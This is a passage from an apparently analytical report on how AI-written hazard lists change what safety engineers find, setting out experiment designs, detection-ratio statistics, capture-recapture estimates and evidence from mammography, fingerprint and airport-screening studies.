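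That last result counts somewhat against the idea that people overlook omissions because they trust whoever made the list. But people may trust a fluent AI differently from a printed fault tree, so a study of AI lists should test credibility again. It could tell some engineers that an AI wrote the list and others that a colleague did.

### Ideas after seeing AI examples

Designers use the term fixation for a related effect, in which an example or a familiar approach makes other ideas harder to think of. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, but that their ideas were more novel. That tradeoff may be good for designing a new product, but it probably isn't for a hazard analysis, where any missing category could include a possible injury.

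De Freitas and colleagues suggest that when someone reads a model's ideas, those ideas may dominate what comes to mind next and block alternatives the person could otherwise have remembered. They also cite evidence that a prompt asking for bolder, more distinct ideas made language models' ideas more varied but barely increased the variety of people's ideas. If engineers respond in the same way, telling them to "think beyond the list" won't restore the search they would have done without it.

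*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters for a chatbot as they could. Everyone first saw an example with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked alone, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could use Midjourney, an AI image generator. Raters who didn't know which group a sketch came from sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds.

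The Midjourney group copied more from the example. The study's statistical model implies that a typical sketch had about 35% of the example's features with Midjourney and 24% without help. Participants often typed words from the design brief into Midjourney, got back robots like the one in the example, and drew those.

Variety is closer to the framing parameter, but the evidence on it is weaker. Not counting each person's first kind of sketch, people with Midjourney produced about 0.75 times as many kinds as people without help. This happens to be close to the 0.8 that Siddique assumed, but the 89% interval runs from 0.47 to 1.17.

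The experiment also shows how easily framing and attention can be confused. People with Midjourney drew about a fifth fewer sketches, apparently because they spent time using it. They drew slightly more per minute of sketching, though neither difference is certain. Adjusting for the number of sketches raises the variety ratio from 0.75 to 0.86, so some of the apparent narrowing may be due to lost drawing time.

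### When people converge on the same ideas

Most research on AI and variety instead measures whether people's ideas become more like each other's. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a large drop in diversity when people had AI help (g = −0.86, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40, where g is the difference in standard deviations). That figure comes from only six experiments in four studies, and their results varied greatly.

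A team can lose variety even if none of its members does. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (Oppenheimer and Patterson, 2025), 244 students had three minutes to list uses for an umbrella or a shield, and some could search Google. Google offered many suggestions for the umbrella, and people who searched listed an average of 9.7 uses for it, compared with 7.8 for the others. But when the researchers pooled the lists of nine or more people, the groups without Google covered more distinct uses. A framing study should therefore report both the kinds each engineer names and the kinds a team would cover together.

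The convergence may come from giving everyone similar suggestions. In an earlier experiment, story writers who received plot ideas from the same prompt wrote more similar stories. Wan and Kalman (2025) revisited it in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, using 300 plots generated from ten invented personas. Writers who saw these more varied plots produced stories as diverse as those of writers without AI. A framing experiment that gives every engineer the same AI list measures the effect of that list, so researchers need several lists for each system to learn about AI lists in general.

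One experiment found the opposite effect. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people to think of a creative use for an everyday object after seeing examples. Seeing many AI ideas made people's answers more different from each other, though not more creative. However, the comparison group saw ideas from earlier participants, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of with no examples. Each person also gave only one answer per object, so the experiment couldn't show whether people ran out of ideas.

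Based on this research, some narrowing is likely when engineers all read the same AI list before searching. The research doesn't provide a value for the framing parameter, because nearly all the participants were inventing stories, uses or designs, where any original idea counts. Engineers have technical documents to search, and the specific machine limits what can go wrong.

### Why 30% of the effort may find half as much

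Siddique's formula treats effort and detection as proportional, so an engineer with 30% of the effort left finds 30% as many hazards. That would be true if each hour of searching produced the same number of new findings, but the first hours usually produce more because more hazards are left to find.

Suppose every remaining hazard has the same chance of turning up in any given minute. The chance of having found a hazard by time t is then:

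detection = 1 − exp(−kt)

If t = 1 is the full session and an unaided engineer finds 85% of the hazards by then, k is 1.90. Shorter searches give:

| Effort | Hazards found | Compared with full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 1 |
| 60% | 68% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.51 |
| 18% | 29% | 0.34 |

An engineer who spends 30% of the usual effort finds 43% of the hazards, about half as many as usual. The last row combines Siddique's losses of attention and time. Spending 30% of the effort in a session cut to 60% of its length leaves 18% of the original effort. At that level, the curve gives 29% of the hazards, while detection proportional to effort would give 15%. With Siddique's other values unchanged, replacing proportional detection with the curve raises r from 0.10 to 0.19 and overall quality from 0.68 to 0.71.

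Cutting both attention and time also lowers detection more than their separate effects predict. Cutting attention alone leaves 0.51 of the original detection and cutting time alone leaves 0.80, so multiplying them predicts 0.41. Making both cuts leaves 0.34, which is 0.83 times that prediction. A cut lowers detection proportionally more when the engineer has already lost the easy gains from extra effort.

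Other curves are possible. Engineers may need the first fifth of a full session to read documents before they can find anything. With only 30% of the session, they would then have an eighth of their usual search time and find 21% of the hazards, a quarter of the usual number. The proportional formula would overestimate how many they find. If some hazards are much easier to find than others, shortening the search would mainly reduce the number of difficult ones found, because engineers find the easy ones quickly.

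Timestamps in unaided engineers' private notes would show the shape of the curve. But people who know they have 45 minutes may work differently from people 45 minutes into a longer session, so some unaided engineers should have a 45-minute limit from the start.

### An experiment that switches the losses on and off

These measurements show where engineers lose findings, but they don't prove what causes the losses. An engineer who spends little time searching may have had few ideas to pursue, for example, so a framing problem could look like an attention problem. Researchers can separate the causes by controlling each one:

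| Loss | Switched off | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Engineers see the AI's list after searching | Engineers see it before searching |
| Attention | A colleague checks the AI's entries | Engineers check entries themselves |
| Retention | Every privately noted hazard goes into the report | Engineers choose what to report after seeing the AI's list |
| Time | Full session | 60% of a full session |

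Two settings for each of four switches make 16 conditions. Comparing conditions that differ in one switch shows the effect of that switch alone.

One combination would require engineers to check the robot's AI list during a search without seeing it, which is impossible. They could instead check an equally long list for another machine, which would take similar effort without revealing the robot's hazards. The match isn't perfect, because checking the robot's list would also teach them something about the robot.

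The experiment also needs engineers who work without any AI list, some with a full session and some with a short one. Their results provide the denominator for r and a check on the switches. When all four switches are off, the aided engineers should find about as many AI-missed hazards as the unaided ones. If they find fewer, the AI is affecting them in some way that the four parameters don't cover.

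Each engineer should review several systems, each in a different condition. Tufano and colleagues did this by asking each developer to review three programs, with a different kind of help for each. Across the group, every system should appear in every condition, with several AI lists per system. The order should be random so that practice and tiredness don't favour one condition.

Randomising the order of sessions won't fully solve the problem if an AI list changes how engineers think in later sessions. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports randomised experiments in which people's ideas could remain more alike even after they stopped using a language model. An engineer who reviews one robot with an AI list may apply the list's categories to the next robot, which would lower the unaided results and hide some of the AI's effect. Some engineers should therefore do all their sessions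 without AI. Researchers can also analyse everyone's first session separately, but with much less data.

### Testing whether the losses multiply

The statistical model predicts whether an engineer reports each real hazard that the AI missed:

log(chance of reporting) = baseline + framing + attention + retention + time + interactions + engineer + system + hazard + AI list + session

Each of the four losses has a coefficient that applies only when its switch is on, and sessions without AI have their own term. The last five terms are random effects that allow for skilled engineers, difficult systems, obscure hazards, misleading lists and sessions that go badly. Tufano and colleagues list the program and the developer's experience as terms in their regression for planted issues, but no term for the individual developer, so their estimates may be less precise than reported.

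The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a framing coefficient of −0.22 would mean that framing multiplies detection by exp(−0.22), or about 0.8. An interaction is an extra coefficient that applies only when two switches are both on. If the losses multiply, as Siddique assumes, every interaction is zero.

Suppose engineers report 85% of the AI-missed hazards with all switches off, 68% with framing on and 51% with the short session. Framing then multiplies detection by 0.8 and the short session multiplies it by 0.6, so multiplying the two effects predicts 41% with both on. If engineers instead report 51%, framing does no further damage once time is short, and the interaction multiplier is 1.25. If they report 34%, the short session makes the effect of framing worse, and the multiplier is 0.83.

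Siddique says a shorter schedule strengthens the other three losses, because engineers rely more on checking, need more confidence to report something the AI didn't list and have no time to leave the AI's frame. This implies multipliers below 1, but the formula has no term for it. The effort curve alone would also produce a multiplier of 0.83 between attention and time, so that result wouldn't by itself show that time pressure changes how engineers divide their effort. The activity logs could show whether it does.

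A standard logistic regression would be misleading here because it works with log odds, and losses that multiply chances don't multiply odds. In the example, detection of 85%, 68%, 51% and 41% fits multiplication exactly, yet a logistic model would show an interaction that multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A model with a log link can be difficult to fit when detection is high, because it may predict chances above 100%. Researchers can instead fit the logistic model, convert its predictions into chances and compare those.

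Four switches produce 11 interactions, so one of them may look important by chance. Vaccaro recommends that researchers register hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and keep planned tests separate from exploratory ones. Vaccaro cites a project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. For this experiment, the natural planned tests are the three interactions with time, because Siddique makes a clear prediction about each.

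### How many sessions a study needs

The precision of r depends on the detection rates and the number of observations in each arm. An observation here is one engineer's chance to find one AI-missed hazard. With n independent observations per arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from r divided by a factor to r multiplied by it:

factor = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n × p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n × p₀)])

Here p₁ is the detection rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. In Taib and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the median rates were 39% and 71%, so r was 0.55. A study with those rates needs about 228 observations per arm to estimate r to within a factor of 1.2, or about 20%. The interval would run from 0.46 to 0.66, with its upper end just below the robot's break-even value of 0.67.

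Observations from one session tend to resemble each other, because an engineer's tiredness or familiarity with the system affects how they review every hazard. Statisticians allow for this with a design effect, which multiplies the required sample. A design effect of 2 doubles the number to 456 observations per arm. If each system has seven hazards that the AI missed, as the robot does, each arm needs 66 sessions.

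Taib and colleagues had ten readers and 14 missed cancers, or 140 readings per arm. If the readings are treated as independent and the medians as average rates, the interval is roughly 0.44 to 0.69, which includes the break-even value. A design effect of 2 widens it to 0.40 to 0.76. So even a fairly strong experimental result can leave it unclear whether a loss of that size would do net harm in the robot review.

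The 16-condition experiment is an efficient way to estimate single losses. Half of all sessions have framing on and half have it off, however the other switches are set, and the same is true for attention, retention and time. If detection rates were similar, about 132 sessions, plus those without AI, would therefore estimate each loss about as precisely as a separate two-arm study. The study would need many more sessions if some conditions lowered detection to the 9% in Siddique's example.

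Testing an interaction means comparing four groups of sessions rather than two, each half as large, so the same precision takes four times as many sessions, or about 528. At four sessions per engineer, that is 132 engineers. Even then, an interaction of 0.83 would have an interval that just reached 1, so a reliable test would need about twice as many sessions. Researchers would also have to plan for dropouts. Tufano and colleagues assigned 120 reviews and received 96, of which they analysed 72 to keep equal numbers for each program and treatment.

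A company or regulator could start with two arms, AI-first review and no AI, and ask engineers in both to keep private notes. With 66 sessions in each arm, it would estimate r to within about 20%, and the notes would show how much of the loss came from hazards that engineers never noted and how much from hazards that they noted but dropped. If most of the loss came from dropped findings, the obvious remedy to test next would be a rule that every noted hazard goes into the report. The more expensive experiment would be needed only if most of the missing hazards never appeared in the notes, since framing, attention and time could then each be responsible.

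## How can missed hazards be counted when no complete list exists?

Engineers' private notes can show which hazards were left out of the report, but someone still has to decide which of the noted hazards are real, and a hazard that nobody thought of won't be in the notes. Siddique gives three reasons why safety analysis is hard to score. Severity depends on the setting, as with the care robot's unexpected arm motion. Nobody can check before deployment that an analysis is complete, and companies often don't share the incident records that would later expose its gaps. Competent engineers also disagree for good reasons, so five of them would draw five different fault trees for the same robot. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, summarises a study in which separate groups applied FMEA to the same process and reached different conclusions about what could fail and how badly.

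Fortunately, researchers can measure the effect of an AI's list without knowing every hazard. The detection ratio r compares two shares of the same unknown total, so the total cancels:

r = (found with the list ÷ total) ÷ (found alone ÷ total) = found with the list ÷ found alone

For the robot engineer, r is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 whether the AI missed seven hazards or seventy. To calculate r, researchers need to know only that each reported hazard is real and that the AI didn't list it. The net gain or loss also depends only on counts of what engineers found. Researchers do need the total number of hazards to say how many remain, which a safety case has to address.

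### Planting hazards

Researchers can alter the design documents so that they contain known hazards. For the care robot, they might remove the rule that stops the arm when a grip sensor fails. They would then:

1. ask independent specialists to confirm that each planted hazard is real and that an engineer could find it from the documents;
2. run the AI on the altered documents and record which planted hazards it misses;
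3. randomly assign engineers to work with or without the AI's list;
4. count how many of the missed hazards each engineer reports.

Planting hazards gives a clear score, as it did in Tufano and colleagues' code reviews, but planted hazards may be easier to find than real ones. If unaided engineers find 95% of them and engineers with the list find 90%, r is 0.95. That is little evidence of how the list affects the search for hazards that take a day of thought to find.

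Planted hazards are more realistic when they come from real mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues, in which professionals inspected software requirements documents. The researchers had put back 15 to 29 defects in each document that people had made while writing it or had caught later in development. A safety team could do the same with hazards that engineers discovered late in earlier projects. The team could also compare how often unaided engineers find the planted hazards and the other real hazards in the same documents. A large difference would show that the planted hazards are unrepresentative.

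Some hazards are hard to plant. Researchers can remove a safeguard from the documents, but a user's misunderstanding of the robot's speech arises from how the two interact. A planted set will therefore probably contain too many faulty parts and too few misunderstandings.

If the AI finds nearly all the planted hazards, researchers can create known omissions by deleting some of its correct entries at random, choosing different ones for each engineer. However, because an AI found the deleted hazards, they may be more conventional than the ones it would really miss.

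### Pooling what everyone finds

Another approach is to combine the hazards found by the AI with those found by every engineer, whether working with or without its help. An assistant rewrites the entries in one style, because an AI's phrasing could reveal where an entry came from. A panel of specialists who don't know the source then decides which hazards are real, merges duplicates and rates severity. Panel members shouldn't see the AI's severity ratings, which could anchor them too.

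*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied a simple version of this to two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK's Ministry of Defence. By the end of the assessment phase, one contractor had listed 40 hazards and the other 41. The two lists together contained 46 different hazards, so the first contractor had found 87% of the combined list and the second 89%. The auditors who compared the lists weren't blinded to which contractor wrote each one, whereas a panel would be.

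A pool of the reviewers' combined findings leaves out any hazard they all missed, so it can overstate how much each reviewer found. Suppose all the robot engineers read the same AI list and together find only 17 of the 20 hazards. An engineer who found 16 would score 94% against the pool, although the true figure is 80%. The pool should therefore include findings from people who never saw the list, preferably people with different specialities.

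### When do two wordings name the same hazard?

Caseley and colleagues' auditors matched many entries easily, but some pairs were hard to match. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". Both could refer to a risk to an operator's hearing, but the second could also mean that noise reveals a military position to the enemy. In another case, one contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the other wrote only "Human error".

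In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had similar trouble matching lists from two teams of healthcare staff. Two researchers matched the lists independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and settled the disagreements by discussion.

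Software can make matching faster, but the match rate depends heavily on how it compares entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that two AI analyses that used synonyms for the same component looked completely different when compared by identifier. Comparing the words in each entry worked better, but still gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. The paper treats the meaning-based rate as an upper limit, since entries with similar meanings may still describe different hazards.

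Matching errors can hide an AI's effect. Suppose the robot engineer words two of the AI's hazards so differently that the panel counts them as new, both with the list and without it. The detection ratio then rises from 0.5 to (3 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.63. The same would happen if the panel accepted two false hazards in each review. Researchers should therefore set the matching rules before they see the results, have two people apply them separately, and report the ratio under a stricter and a looser rule.

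### Giving serious hazards more weight

With the AI's list, the robot engineer gained two hazards and lost three. If only one of these five hazards is critical, and it counts as ten minor ones, the weighted change is 2 − 12 = −10 when the critical hazard is lost and 11 − 3 = +8 when it is gained. A study's conclusion could therefore depend on a single severity rating.

Those ratings are unreliable. In Caseley and colleagues' study, the two contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed. Their ratings differed by one level for seven hazards, by two levels for three hazards, and by three levels for two hazards. A three-level difference means one contractor called the hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Some differences were reasonable, because one design used more toxic materials. In an experiment, the panel should rate every hazard for the same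 described user and setting. Researchers should fix the weights in advance and also report the unweighted count.

Agreement looks higher in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on 3,000 hazard cases from the car industry. Two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. But the cases came from workshops that had already analysed them. If the engineers could see the existing answers, their agreement may partly reflect anchoring to those answers. A panel's agreement is more informative when its members rate hazards from scratch, without a shared draft.

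### Testing against later incidents

A past system offers an answer key that no researcher had to invent. Engineers receive the design documents as they stood before the system entered service, and researchers count how many causes of later accidents they identify. Caseley and colleagues describe a measure of this kind from the Finnish researcher Suokas:

validity = accident-report hazards that the analysis found ÷ all hazards in the accident reports

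Suokas measured 71% for HAZOP. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor took a related approach and studied the completeness of a risk analysis while a chemical plant was being built and operated.

Incidents reveal only some of the hazards. Hazards that the original designers controlled successfully may never cause an accident, and rare ones may not cause one before the system is scrapped. The incidents that did happen also tend to involve hazards that the original analysis missed or underestimated. Researchers have to decide in advance how specific a prediction must be to count, because an entry such as "communication failure" could otherwise be matched to almost any incident.

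Testing an AI model against past incidents has a further problem, because the model may have learned about them in training. In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams chose six consumer products from a US database of 8,753 recalls and asked ChatGPT how each could fail. One product was window blinds, whose cords have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. A model that lists this hazard may be repeating news reports. The study had safety professionals rate the answers and didn't score them against the recalls, but a study that did would face this problem.

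If the model was trained on reports of the incidents or can look them up, it will miss fewer hazards than it would with a new machine. The AI's list would then look more complete than it should, and the experiment would have few omissions to score. Researchers can choose incidents that happened after the model's training data ends and turn off its web access. Unpublished incidents would be better still, but companies would have to release the records. The engineers could also remember a famous accident, so researchers should ask them afterwards whether they recognised the system.

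### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of hazards from two independent lists:

estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) ÷ hazards on both

Suppose one team finds 17 hazards and another finds 14, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 17, so it seems to detect about 71% of hazards. If its 14 hazards are 71% of the total, there are about 20. Together the teams have listed 19, which leaves about one undiscovered.

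Caseley and colleagues compared the contractors' lists twice, using a different auditor each time. At the midpoint, the lists had 45 and 33 hazards with 22 in common, for an estimated total of 67.5. At the end, they had 40 and 41 with 35 in common, and the estimate fell to about 47. The researchers suggest that the hazard identification had matured, which is plausible, but better searching can't reduce the number of hazards that exist. The number of different hazards on the two lists also fell, from 56 to 46, so the contractors or auditors must have removed or merged some entries, or matched them differently.

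Potts and colleagues got a less reassuring result when two teams analysed a clinic service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One team spent two hours on a structured "what if" method and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. Less than half of each list appeared on the other, and the estimated total was 190 risks. The researchers counted each partial match as half. Counting only full matches would raise the estimate to about 260, and counting partial matches as full would lower it to about 150.

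With only two teams, the formula also can't account for some hazards being harder to find than others. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. More teams make it possible to use models that account for these differences. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates.

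### How a shared AI list makes an analysis look complete

If both robot teams had read the same AI list, their findings would probably overlap more. Suppose they still find 17 and 14 hazards, but now have all 14 in common. The estimate falls to 17 × 14 ÷ 14 = 17, the number they have listed, so no hazards seem to be missing, even though the robot has the same hazards as before.

The order of work has a similar effect with one engineer and one AI. In the robot example, the AI lists 13 hazards, the engineer working alone finds 17, and 11 are on both lists. The estimated total is 13 × 17 ÷ 11, or about 20. Independent-first review therefore gives the company a rough estimate of what is missing without extra work. In AI-first review, the engineer keeps all 13 hazards and finishes with 16, so the estimate is 13 × 16 ÷ 13 = 16. However many hazards the engineer adds, the estimate equals the length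 of the final list.

Even when the engineer works independently of the AI, the estimate can be too low because some hazards are hard for both to find. If there are 20 hazards and the engineer finds 12 of the AI's 13 but only 5 of the 7 it missed, the estimate is 18.4. A company should treat the result as a lower estimate of the total.

Removing the AI's entries before comparing two AI-first teams can help. Suppose each team finds three of the seven hazards the AI missed, with one in common. For such small numbers, researchers can use the Chapman formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

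(3 + 1) × (3 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) − 1 = 7

This gives the correct total of seven, but partly by luck. With no hazards in common, the estimate would be 15, and with two in common, it would be about 4.

The correction also fails if the AI's list leads both teams to overlook the same kinds of hazard, because the overlap between their findings can't reveal hazards that neither team found. Something similar happened in Potts and colleagues' study without any AI. Both teams worked from the same diagram, which covered only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both teams' lists. One team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but left the issue out of the final results because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis.

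Expert teams can agree closely and still miss the same hazards. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says that when equivalent expert teams repeated a HAZOP, each missed 5% of the major scenarios the other had found. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about one major scenario in 400. But the consultancy also says that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited didn't properly cover non-continuous operation, such as start-up and shutdown. If two teams both skip start-up, they will miss the same hazards there, so their misses won't be independent.

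To detect a loss of this kind, at least one team has to work without the AI's list, and preferably without the same diagram.

### How researchers grade AI-written analyses

Most current studies score the AI's output against an expert's analysis or ask experts to judge it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, did both with worksheets from four models, including GPT-4o. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. These models are well behind the best now available, but similarity is a risky measure of quality if a worksheet can resemble an expert's when most of its scenarios are invalid.

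Wu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5. They used another AI to grade the written answers and checked 180 of its grades against those of certified engineers. The AI and the engineers ranked the answers in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.95. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly but did much worse at rating risk. The best risk-rating score was 0.261 out of 1, with every risk level counted equally.

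Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. The share of hazards they wrongly placed in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 15% to 41%. An engineer anchored to those ratings would tend to take too little care. But the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model searches for hazards, because each case already specifies the failure and the resulting hazard to the vehicle.

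Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to studying joint work by comparing three ways for experts to use ChatGPT in STPA. They concluded that experts who interact more with ChatGPT might outperform experts working alone. But their human baselines were published analyses, so the comparison doesn't show what the same experts would have found without ChatGPT. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports that AI-supported hazard identification saved expert effort on a manufacturing example but was less complete than experts' work alone. The shortfall could come from gaps in the AI's output, from experts searching less, or from both.

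### An experiment with people

In *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024) randomly assigned 162 civil and construction engineering students to look for hazards in building designs with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT found about 40% more hazards.

That is good evidence of a net gain for novices, but we can't calculate r from it. A student who would find 10 of 20 hazards alone could also gain 40% by copying an AI's list of 14 and never looking beyond it. To calculate r, researchers would need to collect each student's ChatGPT output and count how many real hazards missing from it were found by students in each group. We also can't assume that experienced engineers would gain as much as students.

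No published experiment appears to have measured r among practising safety engineers, but researchers could adapt a design from security testing. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study in which 40 people spent eight hours looking for ways to break into a computer system. The researchers paired participants by experience, gave an AI to one randomly chosen member of each pair, and used common rules to count distinct findings and score their severity. A hazard study would also need to save everything the AI showed each engineer.

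## Would the estimates hold in real safety engineering work?

Until someone measures r among practising safety engineers, a company that wants a value has to use one from another field, such as the 0.55 from mammography or the 0.28 from code review. The participants in those studies worked alone, in short sessions, on material that researchers had prepared. A hazard analysis can take a team months, and years may pass before an accident reveals what the team missed.

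### What differs outside the laboratory

Experimenters need AI errors to study, so they include far more than a good working tool would make, as Taib's and Pesapane's teams did. When errors are rare, people may stop expecting them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), a study of airport security by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, cites research showing that people are less likely to detect rare targets.

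So r could be lower with a good AI in daily use than with a bad one in an experiment. That wouldn't necessarily make the good AI more harmful. Suppose a new version lists 19 of the robot's 20 hazards instead of 13, and the engineer trusts it so completely that r falls from 0.5 to 0. The final report then contains 19 hazards, compared with 16 with the old version and 17 if the engineer worked alone. A value of r measured elsewhere is therefore of little use without the AI's miss rate and the engineers' unaided skill.

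The choice of participants may push the other way. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts tasks that weren't part of their normal work. Three studies of experts doing familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four that found none also tested experts on familiar tasks. (These subgroups add up to ten, not nine, so the survey may count one study twice.)

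Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias comes from people who have no incentive to check the AI properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their AI systems and tasks. A small study of experts can also easily miss a real effect. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists, although reading mammograms is familiar work for them. The survey also reports that people depend more on AI as tasks become more complex, which is a bad sign for hazard analysis. Only 12 of its 41 papers tested a system on the experts it was meant for.

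Reliance can also change over months of use, and Stein and Siddique expect it to change in different ways. Detecting such a change takes a lot of data. Suppose that in the first three months engineers find 60% of the hazards an AI missed, and in the same quarter a year later they find 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a study needs about 170 opportunities to find such a hazard in each quarter. A design effect of 2 doubles this to 340. If the AI misses seven hazards per system, that requires nearly 50 analyses a quarter, so most companies would have to pool their results.

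By then, the AI may have changed. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes testing each new version of a prompt against benchmark cases and recording which model version produced each analysis. Some cases would leave out a document, so that the correct output is to report a gap. These tests don't measure the AI's effect on the reviewer, but they could show when to measure it again. If a new version misses different kinds of hazard or produces a much longer list, the old r may no longer apply.

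### Fingerprint lists reordered in secret

People who know they are in an experiment may look harder because they expect to find something. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) avoided this by testing 23 fingerprint examiners who thought they were doing ordinary casework. AFIS, an automated fingerprint identification system, compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. The examiner then decides whether any match.

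The researchers prepared lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 marks, using a research database of just over 3,000 people's prints. For each mark, some examiners received a list with the true match at the top, some with the match lower down, and some with no match at all. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, and they made 55,200 comparisons in total.

| Position of the true match | Share of matches missed |
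|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

The differences weren't statistically significant. Examiners found 71.4% of the matches in the three lower positions combined and 73.8% of those at the top, a ratio of 0.97. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.02, so a low ranking did not halve detection as the lack of an AI flag seemed to in the mammogram study.

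But ranking an item low is a much weaker signal than leaving it out. The match was still on the list, so the examiners had to judge it, whereas an engineer doesn't have to consider a hazard that the AI left out.

Ranking seemed to affect the examiners in other ways. They spent longer on a match when it was at the top of the list, and among quick comparisons they missed more of the matches lower down. The second result is hard to interpret because ranking also affected how long they spent. In another of the researchers' experiments, which changed the AFIS scores as well as the order, position had no significant effect on time. The 49 false identifications were concentrated near the top of the lists. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, and each time the true match was lower on the list than the candidate they chose.

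Even this experiment wasn't quite like normal work. About half of the lists contained a match, whereas most real searches don't find one.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports continuously test security staff by inserting false images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and immediately learn whether the image was false. Buser and colleagues analysed four years of these tests at one European airport, covering 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. The false images appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew that the system was monitoring them.

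The researchers then checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose score on the false images was one standard deviation higher had about 46% higher odds of catching the real item. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the false images. The false images therefore helped identify the better screeners but overstated how often they would catch a real item.

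Realism may be part of the reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of false images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible artifacts or showed unrealistic situations. A hazard that a researcher adds to a design document could stand out in the same way.

Screeners' scores on the false images rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images. A company that reuses its planted hazards would face the same uncertainty, and could mistake reviewers' familiarity with the hazards for resistance to the AI's influence.

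The airport data also show how many tests it takes to score one person reliably. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough indication, took about 100 false images per screener in the earlier periods. By the same formula, an engineer who met 12 planted hazards a year would get a score with a reliability of about 0.22, assuming engineers differ as much as screeners do. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. A company could use planted hazards to monitor a department, but shouldn't judge individual engineers by them.

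### Measuring live work without planting anything

A company can learn a lot by choosing at random which teams get the AI first. If it plans to give a hazard tool to 12 teams over a year, it can draw lots and start one team each month. In the sixth month, six teams have the tool and six don't, so a new deadline or design policy would affect both groups.

Staggering the start also helps separate habituation from software updates, because on any date some teams have used the tool much longer than others, but an update reaches them all at once. The AI should also analyse the systems of teams that are still waiting, with its output hidden, so that researchers know which of those teams' findings it missed.

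Once every team has the tool, the company can withhold the AI's list in a random fifth of analyses until the engineers have recorded their own. Nobody receives false information, and the engineers still get the list before they finish. Stein recommends periodic manual reviews to maintain people's skills, and these analyses could also serve that purpose.

With 60 analyses a year, 12 would start without the list. If each system had seven hazards that the AI missed, detection rates were like those in the mammogram study and the design effect were 2, an r of 0.55 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.72. Differences between the systems would probably widen this interval. If engineers lose skill through relying on the AI, they will find fewer hazards in the sessions without it, and r will rise even though their work has got worse. To detect this, the company needs a record of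 what its engineers found before it adopted the tool.

### Safety and consent

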